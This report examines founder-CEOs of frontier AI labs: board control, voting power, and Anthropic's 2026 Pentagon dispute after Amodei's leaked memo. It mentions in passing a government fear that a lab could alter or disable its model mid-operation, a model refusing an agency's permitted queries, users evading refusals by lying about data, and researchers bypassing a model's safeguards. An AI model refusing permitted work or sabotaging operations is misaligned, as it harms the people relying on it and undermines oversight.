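# Founder-CEOs of frontier AI labs: what their statements do to their companies, and who can restrain or replace them

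## Who leads the frontier labs and what their boards do

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Five of them dominate discussion in the United States and Britain: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. As of December 2026, a founder leads each of them. Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta are founder-CEOs, chief executives who helped found their companies. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and has run it as a Google employee since Google bought it in 2014. His superior is Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, who joined Google as a product manager and founded neither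 company. Pichai is the only professional manager among these executives, meaning a chief executive whom a board chose for experience in running companies.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June and renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in July. Musk founded both companies, so he still counts as a founder, but the relevant board is now SpaceX's.

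Anthropic went public on 19 November, five months after SpaceX, which included xAI when it listed. Meta and Google had been public for well over a decade. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reprint of a CBS News report, describes Anthropic as the first frontier lab to go public, which is true only among labs that do little besides AI. Of the five companies, only OpenAI is still not publicly traded. It filed preliminary paperwork in June, as Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported, but Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

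| Lab | Leader | Founder? | Listed? | Legal home of the company whose board decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Co-founder | No | Delaware |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Co-founder | Yes, November 2026 | Delaware |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk | Founder of xAI and SpaceX | Yes, through SpaceX, June 2026 | Texas |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Co-founder | Yes, 2012 | Delaware |
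| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind, now an employee of Google | Yes, through Alphabet (Google listed in 2004) | Delaware |

### How a board appoints and dismisses a chief executive

A company's state of incorporation matters because that state's law governs dealings between its shareholders, directors and executives, wherever its offices are. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, shows on its first page that the company is incorporated in Delaware, though it works from San Francisco. OpenAI's for-profit company is also incorporated in Delaware, as are Meta and Alphabet, according to their annual reports for 2025. SpaceX is the exception, having moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The basic chain of authority is the same in both states, but a fight over control of SpaceX would ordinarily go before Texas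 judges rather than Delaware's Court of Chancery, the specialist court that has decided most of the well-known American cases on boards.

Shareholders elect directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. The directors can also dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did to Altman in November 2023, usually by a simple majority and without giving a reason. An employment contract may entitle the dismissed executive to money but will not normally prevent the dismissal. Most chief executives also sit on the board, and dismissal does not by itself remove them from it. In an ordinary Delaware company, only shareholders can vote to remove a director.

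A shareholder with most of the votes can therefore override the board by replacing its directors. Suppose a founder holds 55% of the votes in a company with seven directors, and four of them vote to dismiss him as chief executive. He loses the job immediately. But in Delaware a majority of the votes is normally enough to remove directors before their terms end, with or without cause. The founder can vote out the four and elect replacements, and the new board can reappoint him. Directors who know this may never vote to dismiss him. A controlling shareholder can use the same power to remove a chief executive who owns few shares, by replacing directors until a majority agrees to dismiss him.

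A staggered board, a common arrangement, slows all this down. Directors serve three-year terms, and only a third of the seats come up for election each year. With such a board, Delaware's default rule lets shareholders remove a director early only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Anthropic plans to adopt a staggered board once its founders' special voting share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing.

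Directors making these decisions owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and in the interest of the company and its shareholders, not their own. A director who steered a large chip order to a supplier that she secretly owned would breach it. Courts are strict about self-dealing, but they rarely second-guess a decision that disinterested directors reached honestly and on good information. A board that studies a founder's conduct can therefore usually keep or dismiss him without breaching the duty. Whether to replace a founder is mostly a business question, which the law leaves to whoever controls the board.

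OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It has told investors that it chose not to build image and video generators, which it thought commercially attractive, in order to keep its computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report. An ordinary company could have made the same choice, but a PBC's directors may defend a costly decision by pointing to the purpose itself, without having to argue that it will eventually make money. A PBC board could therefore keep a chief executive whose candour loses sales, or dismiss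 one who makes plenty of money while neglecting the purpose, though the duty to balance doesn't specify how to decide either case.

Voting power often has little to do with how much of a company somebody owns. Supervoting shares carry more votes than their holder's ownership stake alone would give. Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta, for instance, have ten votes each, while the public's have one. When one holder or group elects most of a listed company's directors, stock exchanges class the company as controlled and exempt it from some governance rules. Anthropic qualifies because a body of trustees generally elects most of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations, where an ordinary listed company would need independent directors.

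Anthropic's public shareholders get one vote per share, but they have no prospect of winning a contested vote, since the seven co-founders jointly cast 50.1% of the votes on most matters that reach shareholders. Columnists have sometimes overstated the effect on outside investors. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary on the filing, says public shareholders have "zero voice" in how the company is run. The distinction matters little to somebody hoping to change the chief executive, but a large protest vote can still embarrass a board that it cannot defeat.

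### Three risks that are easy to confuse

Some people worry that a founder-CEO's words may harm the company, others that the company may be unable to function without its leader, and others that nobody may have the power to remove that leader. An editor or a good lawyer can help with careless words but can't provide a successor, and even a well-prepared successor can't take over if the incumbent controls the votes and refuses to leave.

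Amodei's words harmed Anthropic in March 2026, when one of his memos leaked. According to *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026), he had attacked OpenAI in it and called President Trump a petty dictator. People familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the administration was furious, and that the memo encouraged officials to carry out a threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in defence contracts. The episode did not show that Anthropic could not run without Amodei, or that nobody could restrain or remove him. Albergotti thought the board would be shortsighted to replace him with a professional manager, which assumes that the board could have done so.

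The chipmaker Nvidia is the clearest case of key-person risk, the loss a company would suffer if one particular person left or became unable to lead. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had run it ever since. His sudden exit in November 2026 rattled investors, according to the CBS report that Ya Libnan reprinted. Nvidia's shares carry one vote each and Huang owns a few per cent of them, so the board could have dismissed him at any time. He has since returned.

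Zuckerberg is hard to remove as Meta's chief executive because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes. The Straits Times recounts that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholder activists who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. The activists objected to Meta's policy rather than to Zuckerberg's statements. Another chief executive might have run Meta just as well or better, but the activists could not outvote Zuckerberg to find out. This does not show that his control caused the settlement, since a board answerable to ordinary shareholders might also have resisted the activists.

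The risks can combine in one person, and Musk is the usual example. The Straits Times describes shares in Tesla, the carmaker he also runs, as notoriously volatile depending on his latest social media post. He has about 20% of the votes at Tesla and 84% at SpaceX, according to *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on the Financial Times. Tesla's other shareholders could therefore in principle outvote him, while SpaceX's could not. If the two companies merged and his supervoting shares carried over, Parekh puts his share of the combined votes at about 74%, so Tesla's investors would lose even that theoretical power. Legal experts thought in June that shareholders who objected to such a merger could do little about it, according to *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (The Business Times, 2026).

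### Why these executives' words carry unusual weight

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In its filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and lists Amodei's own reputation among the risks to its business. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that this was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

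Outsiders find statements like these hard to weigh. The head of a lab sees systems that nobody outside has tested, so his warning is some evidence of danger. But he also has a product to sell, and saying it could threaten civilisation can make it sound powerful. People react to the warnings even when they disagree about whether they are hearing evidence or marketing, and sometimes the companies act on them too. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the development of increasingly powerful models, and Altman and Musk backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). That same weekend, Altman gave the work still needed on safety as a reason for not listing OpenAI that year, in an interview reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

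These executives also bargain with governments over more than price. Anthropic refused a term that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan recounts that Trump said in February he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Albergotti, citing people involved in the discussions, reported that the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute when the March memo came out. In such delicate talks, officials can read a sentence meant for colleagues as the company's real position, and may trust it more than the official one because they weren't meant to see it.

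A chief executive could avoid the problem by telling the staff nothing of interest, but that is harder at a frontier lab than at most companies, because the staff are few, valuable and able to leave. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous twelve months, according to figures the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took from the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Many of them could join a rival or start one, as the OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic did. People in that position expect to hear what the boss really thinks. By Albergotti's account, Amodei discussed his views openly on the office messaging system in Anthropic's early days and trusted his colleagues to keep them private. The habit continued after Anthropic outgrew the small research group for which it made sense.

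Staff can also speak for themselves. In September an Anthropic researcher quit with a public warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported. A chief executive who plays down the danger to reassure investors may lose such employees, while one who plays it up to keep them will also be heard by investors and officials. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The statement could reassure employees, but it also gave new shareholders notice that their returns might have to wait. Anthropic was still in court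 against the Pentagon when he made it.

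## What happened when an Anthropic memo leaked in March 2026

Amodei's memo came at the end of a long contract dispute with the Pentagon, and people later blamed it for some things the dispute had already caused. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding that they should. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

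These undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The restrictions were only promises in a contract, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a use it disliked. Amodei wanted to keep them because he thought Claude too unreliable to run lethal weapons, and because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that no one anticipated when existing laws were written. Over the winter, he and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses by email. Both sides also argued in public, Amodei in a long January essay and a New York Times interview.

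### From the ultimatum to the apology

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The threats are hard to reconcile, since a company can hardly be both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them. Amodei replied on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, but said it could not "in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon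 wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" had made a disastrous mistake. He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. "This decision is final," he added. The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

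Amodei wrote to his staff within hours. His message of about 1,600 words went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Much of it explained why Anthropic had not accepted the kind of technical safeguards that OpenAI's deal relied on. He argued that a model can't determine whether a human is approving each strike or whether the data it is given came from Americans, and that a user can often get round its refusals by lying about the data. He called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He also told staff that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. That was the use Anthropic feared most, and it refused the offer.

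The rest was angrier. Amodei described some of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon as "just straight up lies" and OpenAI's employees as "sort of a gullible bunch". He accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily. The administration disliked Anthropic, he wrote, partly because the company had not donated to Trump or "given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)". That wording is less direct than the "petty dictator" of Albergotti's paraphrase, but it was probably no more welcome at the White House.

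Amodei wrote the leaked post on Friday 27 February 2026, and The Information published it on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published on 5 March, he said that the post was six days old and that he had written it within a few hours of the announcements by Trump, Hegseth and OpenAI. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) also says he wrote it that Friday. Other press accounts have muddled the dates. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026) says the post surfaced on the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, while Albergotti begins his account on Wednesday 4 March without saying when Amodei wrote it.

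Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter on the day of the leak, and Amodei responded to both in a statement the next day. He promised to challenge the designation in court and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. He denied that Anthropic had leaked the post, apologised for its tone, and said it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also apologised in an interview with The Economist, according to TBPN Digest.

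He did not say which of his claims he now thought were wrong. In the statement, he did not retract his criticism of OpenAI's safeguards or his accusation that Altman and the Pentagon had misled people, and it contained no apology to Altman or to the OpenAI staff he had called gullible. He also did not withdraw his political explanation of the dispute. Doing so would have been awkward, because four days later Anthropic went to court to argue that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

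### Did the memo cause the designation?

If Albergotti's sources were right that the leak pushed officials into carrying out their threat, the officials would probably still have been undecided on 4 March and made their decision afterwards. If the contract dispute was enough by itself, they would probably have decided before the leak, for reasons unrelated to the memo.

Documents that later emerged in court point more to the contract dispute than to Amodei's post as the cause of the designation. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, the day before The Information published its article about the post. Lin found that nothing in the determination mentioned the post, and nothing in the record suggested that officials knew of it when Hegseth signed. One of the post's 2,000 recipients could have passed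 it to the Pentagon before then. But Michael cited the article in a declaration on 17 March, when the government was defending the designation in court. The government therefore had reason to show that officials had read the post before Hegseth signed, but it produced no evidence that they had.

Reporters could not have known most of this in the first week of March. Hegseth's announcement on X did not complete the designation, because the law also required him to consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure would do, and notify Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) noted that days had passed after the deadline without a formal designation, so the threat looked unfulfilled. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic did not receive one of the signed determinations until 19 March. The leak and a formal letter came on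 the same Wednesday, so outsiders would naturally have thought the leak caused the letter.

Albergotti's sources may still have been right about a narrower point, that the leak hurt the chances of a deal. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here." Lin took the email as a sign that the Pentagon did not really think Anthropic was dangerous. It also suggests that the two sides might have reached a deal, which might have ended the designation. The memo leaked after that email, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that by the morning of 6 March Michael had declared that there was no active negotiation. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought the leak had damaged the chances of a compromise and that Amodei's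 best hope might be a full apology for the line about praising Trump.

This is the best argument that the memo did serious harm, and it rests mostly on timing. The formal letter arrived on the same day, and Anthropic's promise to sue could also have ended the talks. Michael had warned in his email that he was running out of time. He had also called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex" before the memo was public, so there was already little goodwill. On a podcast two days after the leak, Michael said he did not want weapons makers using Claude because Anthropic was too attached to its own policy preferences, a complaint that dated from the start of the dispute. The memo probably did not cause the designation. It may have prevented a settlement that would have lifted it, but nobody has shown that the two sides would have signed one.

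### What the courts made of the government's motive

Hegseth had issued the two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies across the government exclude risky suppliers. By late November, Anthropic had won against one designation and lost against the other.

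| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Does the law require hostile intent by the supplier? | Yes | No |
| Claim that the government punished Anthropic's speech | Accepted | Rejected |
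| Later steps | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October; government opposed it on 18 November |

Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael had complained that Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He had also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe, because the Pentagon had threatened to treat the company as essential and had kept negotiating with it after designating it. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's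 Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On this account, public criticism by Anthropic, and by Amodei in particular, helped bring about the designation. The company had made that criticism deliberately, and stricter rules about internal messages would not have stopped Amodei from publishing an essay, giving an interview or refusing the Pentagon's terms in a signed statement. A board that considered the designation too damaging to accept would have had to object to his public position, and perhaps to the company's policy on weapons and surveillance, before addressing his internal messages.

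The D.C. Circuit was more favorable to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, and its order traced Hegseth's decision to Anthropic's refusal in the contract dispute, as excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September the majority held that Hegseth only had to be reasonable. It pointed to Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and to Anthropic's suggestion that a military operation might break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A model that refused to cooperate in combat could get people killed, whatever its makers intended. The dissenting judge thought that the Supply Chain Security Act also required malicious intent.

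Lin had given much less weight to what appear to be the same incidents. The refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation. Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different laws, but the government's motive remains in dispute. Those who think the designation was a pretext include 17 former national security officials, who asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the decision had come first, "with rationales supplied after the fact". This argument also counts against the memo as a cause, since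 it puts the real decision on 27 February.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it that Friday, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs had acted by 3 March. The Information had not yet published the memo, so none of these agencies can have been reacting to it. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on 5 March it gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products.

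The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or about half of one per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate, which The Decoder put at roughly $19 billion in early March. The greater danger was that every defence contractor would have to stop using Claude, as Hegseth's post demanded. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued in court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars. But the formal designation was much narrower than the post. Microsoft's lawyers concluded within a day or so that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. In Lin's court the government conceded that contractors could use Claude for non-military work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments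 in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Anthropic won in California but did not regain its military work. The preliminary injunction of 26 March (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers as long as it did so lawfully. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) said the government "only had to win once to create risks for all involved". Federal contractors that rely on Claude may have to remove it from their products or breach their contracts. The government opposed a rehearing the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

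Ordinary customers had mostly reacted before the leak, and in Anthropic's favour. Axios credited a surge in new users to Amodei's stand against the Pentagon, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Investors were less pleased. Some had contacted the administration by 3 March to calm the dispute, and a person briefed on the matter told Reuters, "It's an ego and diplomacy problem." Reuters also reported that if Amodei now gave in, he would alienate the employees and consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Despite the investors' frustration, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion by June.

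The damage from the memo itself is easier to see among people who already agreed with Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, and several sympathisers objected when Amodei called OpenAI's staff gullible, Nolan reported. Yet about a week after the leak, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The insult may have put some OpenAI employees off working for Amodei, which would matter because Anthropic recruits from its rivals, but Anthropic still grew to about 5,300 employees by the end of September.

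Relations with the administration improved before they got worse again. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and Amodei had what the company called productive talks with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model even though the Pentagon still officially regarded Anthropic as a risk. Gregory C. Allen, a defence-technology specialist, had argued in March that the government should put up with the friction because punishing Amodei over a leaked post would set back its relations with Silicon Valley, and for a few weeks the government seemed to be doing roughly that.

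In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models. The immediate cause was that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary. But according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), the Pentagon fight had already deepened officials' dislike of Anthropic. The memo may have contributed to that dislike, though it is difficult to say how much, since officials also had months of public argument, two lawsuits and a powerful hacking model to worry about.

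### The habit of writing candidly to everyone

Amodei had good reason by then to expect a leak. In July 2025 Kylie Robison reported in WIRED on an earlier message to staff, in which he said Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted the money would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The leak was embarrassing for a company that warned about authoritarian governments acquiring powerful AI, but Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

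In both the Gulf message and the March message about the Pentagon, Amodei gave his staff the actual reasoning behind a hard decision, including the parts that reflected badly on the company, in language he would not have used in public. Employees value that candour, but it also gives journalists far better quotations than a press release does. Unlike the Gulf message, the March one discussed the motives of people who were still deciding how to treat Anthropic.

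Albergotti thought the memo was unnecessary because everyone at the company already knew from Amodei's public protest how he felt. But staff did learn things from it that weren't in his public statement, such as the Pentagon's late offer on bulk data and his detailed case against OpenAI's safeguards. He could have told them this without the insults, and a leak would then have done far less damage and might even have helped Anthropic's case. The insults did have some purpose, though. Amodei wrote that he was worried about OpenAI's employees believing Altman's version of events and that it was important to push back, so the memo was meant partly to influence people at another company and was never going to be very private.

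He made no promise in his apology about how he would write to staff in future. He said that 27 February had been "a difficult day for the company", which explains the tone of one post but not why he sends such posts to thousands of people. Albergotti called him a fast learner, expected him to become more calculating, and wondered whether Anthropic could keep its soul in the process.

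## The case for keeping a founder in charge

Albergotti called it shortsighted to replace Amodei with a professional manager. He argued briefly that Amodei learns fast and has adapted to running something much bigger than a research group, but he didn't explain what a professional manager would do worse. Investors, scholars and Anthropic have supplied most of the rest of the argument.

The head of a lab has to commit money to computing power years before he knows whether customers will pay for it, choose which research to back, and decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. A leader who has done the research himself can judge what his scientists tell him. Amodei's admirers see him as the visionary behind GPT-3, the OpenAI project that led to ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Hassabis is also a scientist, and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting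 the structures of proteins. This argument fits Altman less well, because he was a start-up investor before he ran OpenAI. But his staff are loyal to him, and most of them threatened to follow him when the board dismissed him in 2023. Employees who joined a lab because they trusted its founder may not trust a hired successor.

Founders may also be more willing to lose money for a mission. In October 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying its Mythos models over hacking risks, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. A manager with no history at the company might have found that delay harder to justify. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and he gave it while answering a critic of Anthropic's safety record. The critic had complained that Anthropic had changed its pledge to halt development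 if it couldn't keep the risks down, a change it made while its founders were in charge.

The pressure on a chief executive to put quarterly results first depends much more on who elects the board than on who founded the company. People who favour founders often add that a hired manager would have to give in to that pressure. But Pichai is a hired manager, and disappointed shareholders can't replace his board because Google's two founders still hold most of the votes at Alphabet. A professional manager at Anthropic would likewise answer to a board chosen mostly by the trustees and co-founders.

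Albergotti's claim that Amodei learns from mistakes is harder to assess. Amodei apologised quickly in March, but his message about Gulf investment had already leaked before then. In September 2025, Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology* reported that he had sometimes ignored his policy advisers' suggestions to tone down his opposition to the administration, and that he meant to speak out "regardless of what the cost is". His public statements since the apology are more careful, but he wrote them for publication, so they are weak evidence of what he would send his staff the next time a rival or a minister made him angry.

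### What Anthropic and its backers claim for founders

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz made the general case for founder-CEOs in *Why We Prefer Founding CEOs*, an essay on why his firm, a16z, prefers to invest in companies whose founders will run them. He argued that founders had run most of the great technology companies for a very long time, and listed them, beginning with Acer, Adobe and Amazon. He was disputing the conventional wisdom that a founder should make way for a professional CEO once the product had found its market. The list leaves out founders whose companies failed under them, and Horowitz's firm competes for the business of founders who want to remain CEO. Still, the list shows that a founder can learn to run a very large company.

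Anthropic makes the narrower claim, in its prospectus, that its seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. The founders control the company, and the claim helps to justify that control, so it is weak evidence. Their conduct is better evidence. All seven have stayed for more than five years, and they have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. The pledge should weaken any personal temptation to chase the share price, but they may still want the company to beat its rivals.

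On listing day, Amodei promised not to bend to business or political pressure in training or releasing AI systems. According to Hindustan Times, he said Anthropic would pace both until it was confident that the systems were safe and would stay under human control. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who had read the prospectus a few weeks earlier, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he read it, the company would let in outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow the overall pace of AI development only if the whole industry did.

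The two positions are compatible, since a company can hold back one unsafe model without slowing down in general. But Amodei named no test that a model must pass and no penalty for releasing it too early. Shareholders can't force him to keep the promise or to break it, because the founders outvote them.

### Why a founder might need protected control

Law professors Goshen and Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), offer the most developed theory of why keeping a founder in control could be good for everybody. They argue that entrepreneurs want control mostly to protect themselves from their investors' doubts, whereas many scholars had assumed that controlling shareholders want it so that they can divert money to themselves. An entrepreneur has what they call an idiosyncratic vision if she sincerely believes that her plan will earn more than the market's normal return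 but can't prove it to outsiders.

Such a plan may take years to work. If results are poor in the meantime, the founder may be incompetent, lazy or unlucky, and investors often can't tell which. Even when they know everything she knows, they may simply disagree with her about the future. Investors who can fire her will therefore sometimes fire a founder whose plan would have succeeded. If she controls the votes, they can't make that mistake, but they also can't remove her when she is incompetent. Economists call the resulting losses to investors "agency costs". Goshen and Hamdani conclude that founders and investors have to balance these two risks, and that different companies will sensibly balance them differently.

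Goshen and Hamdani's example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they shut the company down. At his second company he again resisted going into production, and the investors replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great business successes of the century. But the investors who replaced Ford also did well, because Leland renamed the second company Cadillac and produced the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge this and say they don't mean that entrepreneurs are always right.

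The theory fits part of Amodei's position. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* recounts his argument that a safety-minded company can succeed commercially and so draw its rivals into a "race to the top". If he is right, caution that looks expensive now will eventually pay off, and an impatient board could ruin the plan by firing him too soon. But Goshen and Hamdani use "vision" to mean a plan to make money, which all shareholders then share in proportion to their holdings. If safety costs Anthropic money and never earns it back, their theory gives shareholders no reason to accept the loss. The case for keeping Amodei would then have to rest on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and on its having warned investors before they bought.

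Goshen and Hamdani's main argument concerns founders who own most of the company as well as most of the votes, and so bear most of the loss when they are wrong. Anthropic's co-founders get their voting majority from a special share rather than from the size of their stakes, so they bear less of the loss if they stubbornly stick to a bad decision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder-CEO may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that increases his own impact while exposing the company to excessive risk.

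Chief executives haven't usually stayed for life at companies where some shares carry extra votes. *CEO Turnover at Dual Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) compared American companies that had venture capital backing before they listed. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the listing at companies with such shares, against 4.4 years at similar companies with one class of share. Zuckerberg is unusual in having run Meta for 14 years since it listed.

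### How founder-led companies have performed

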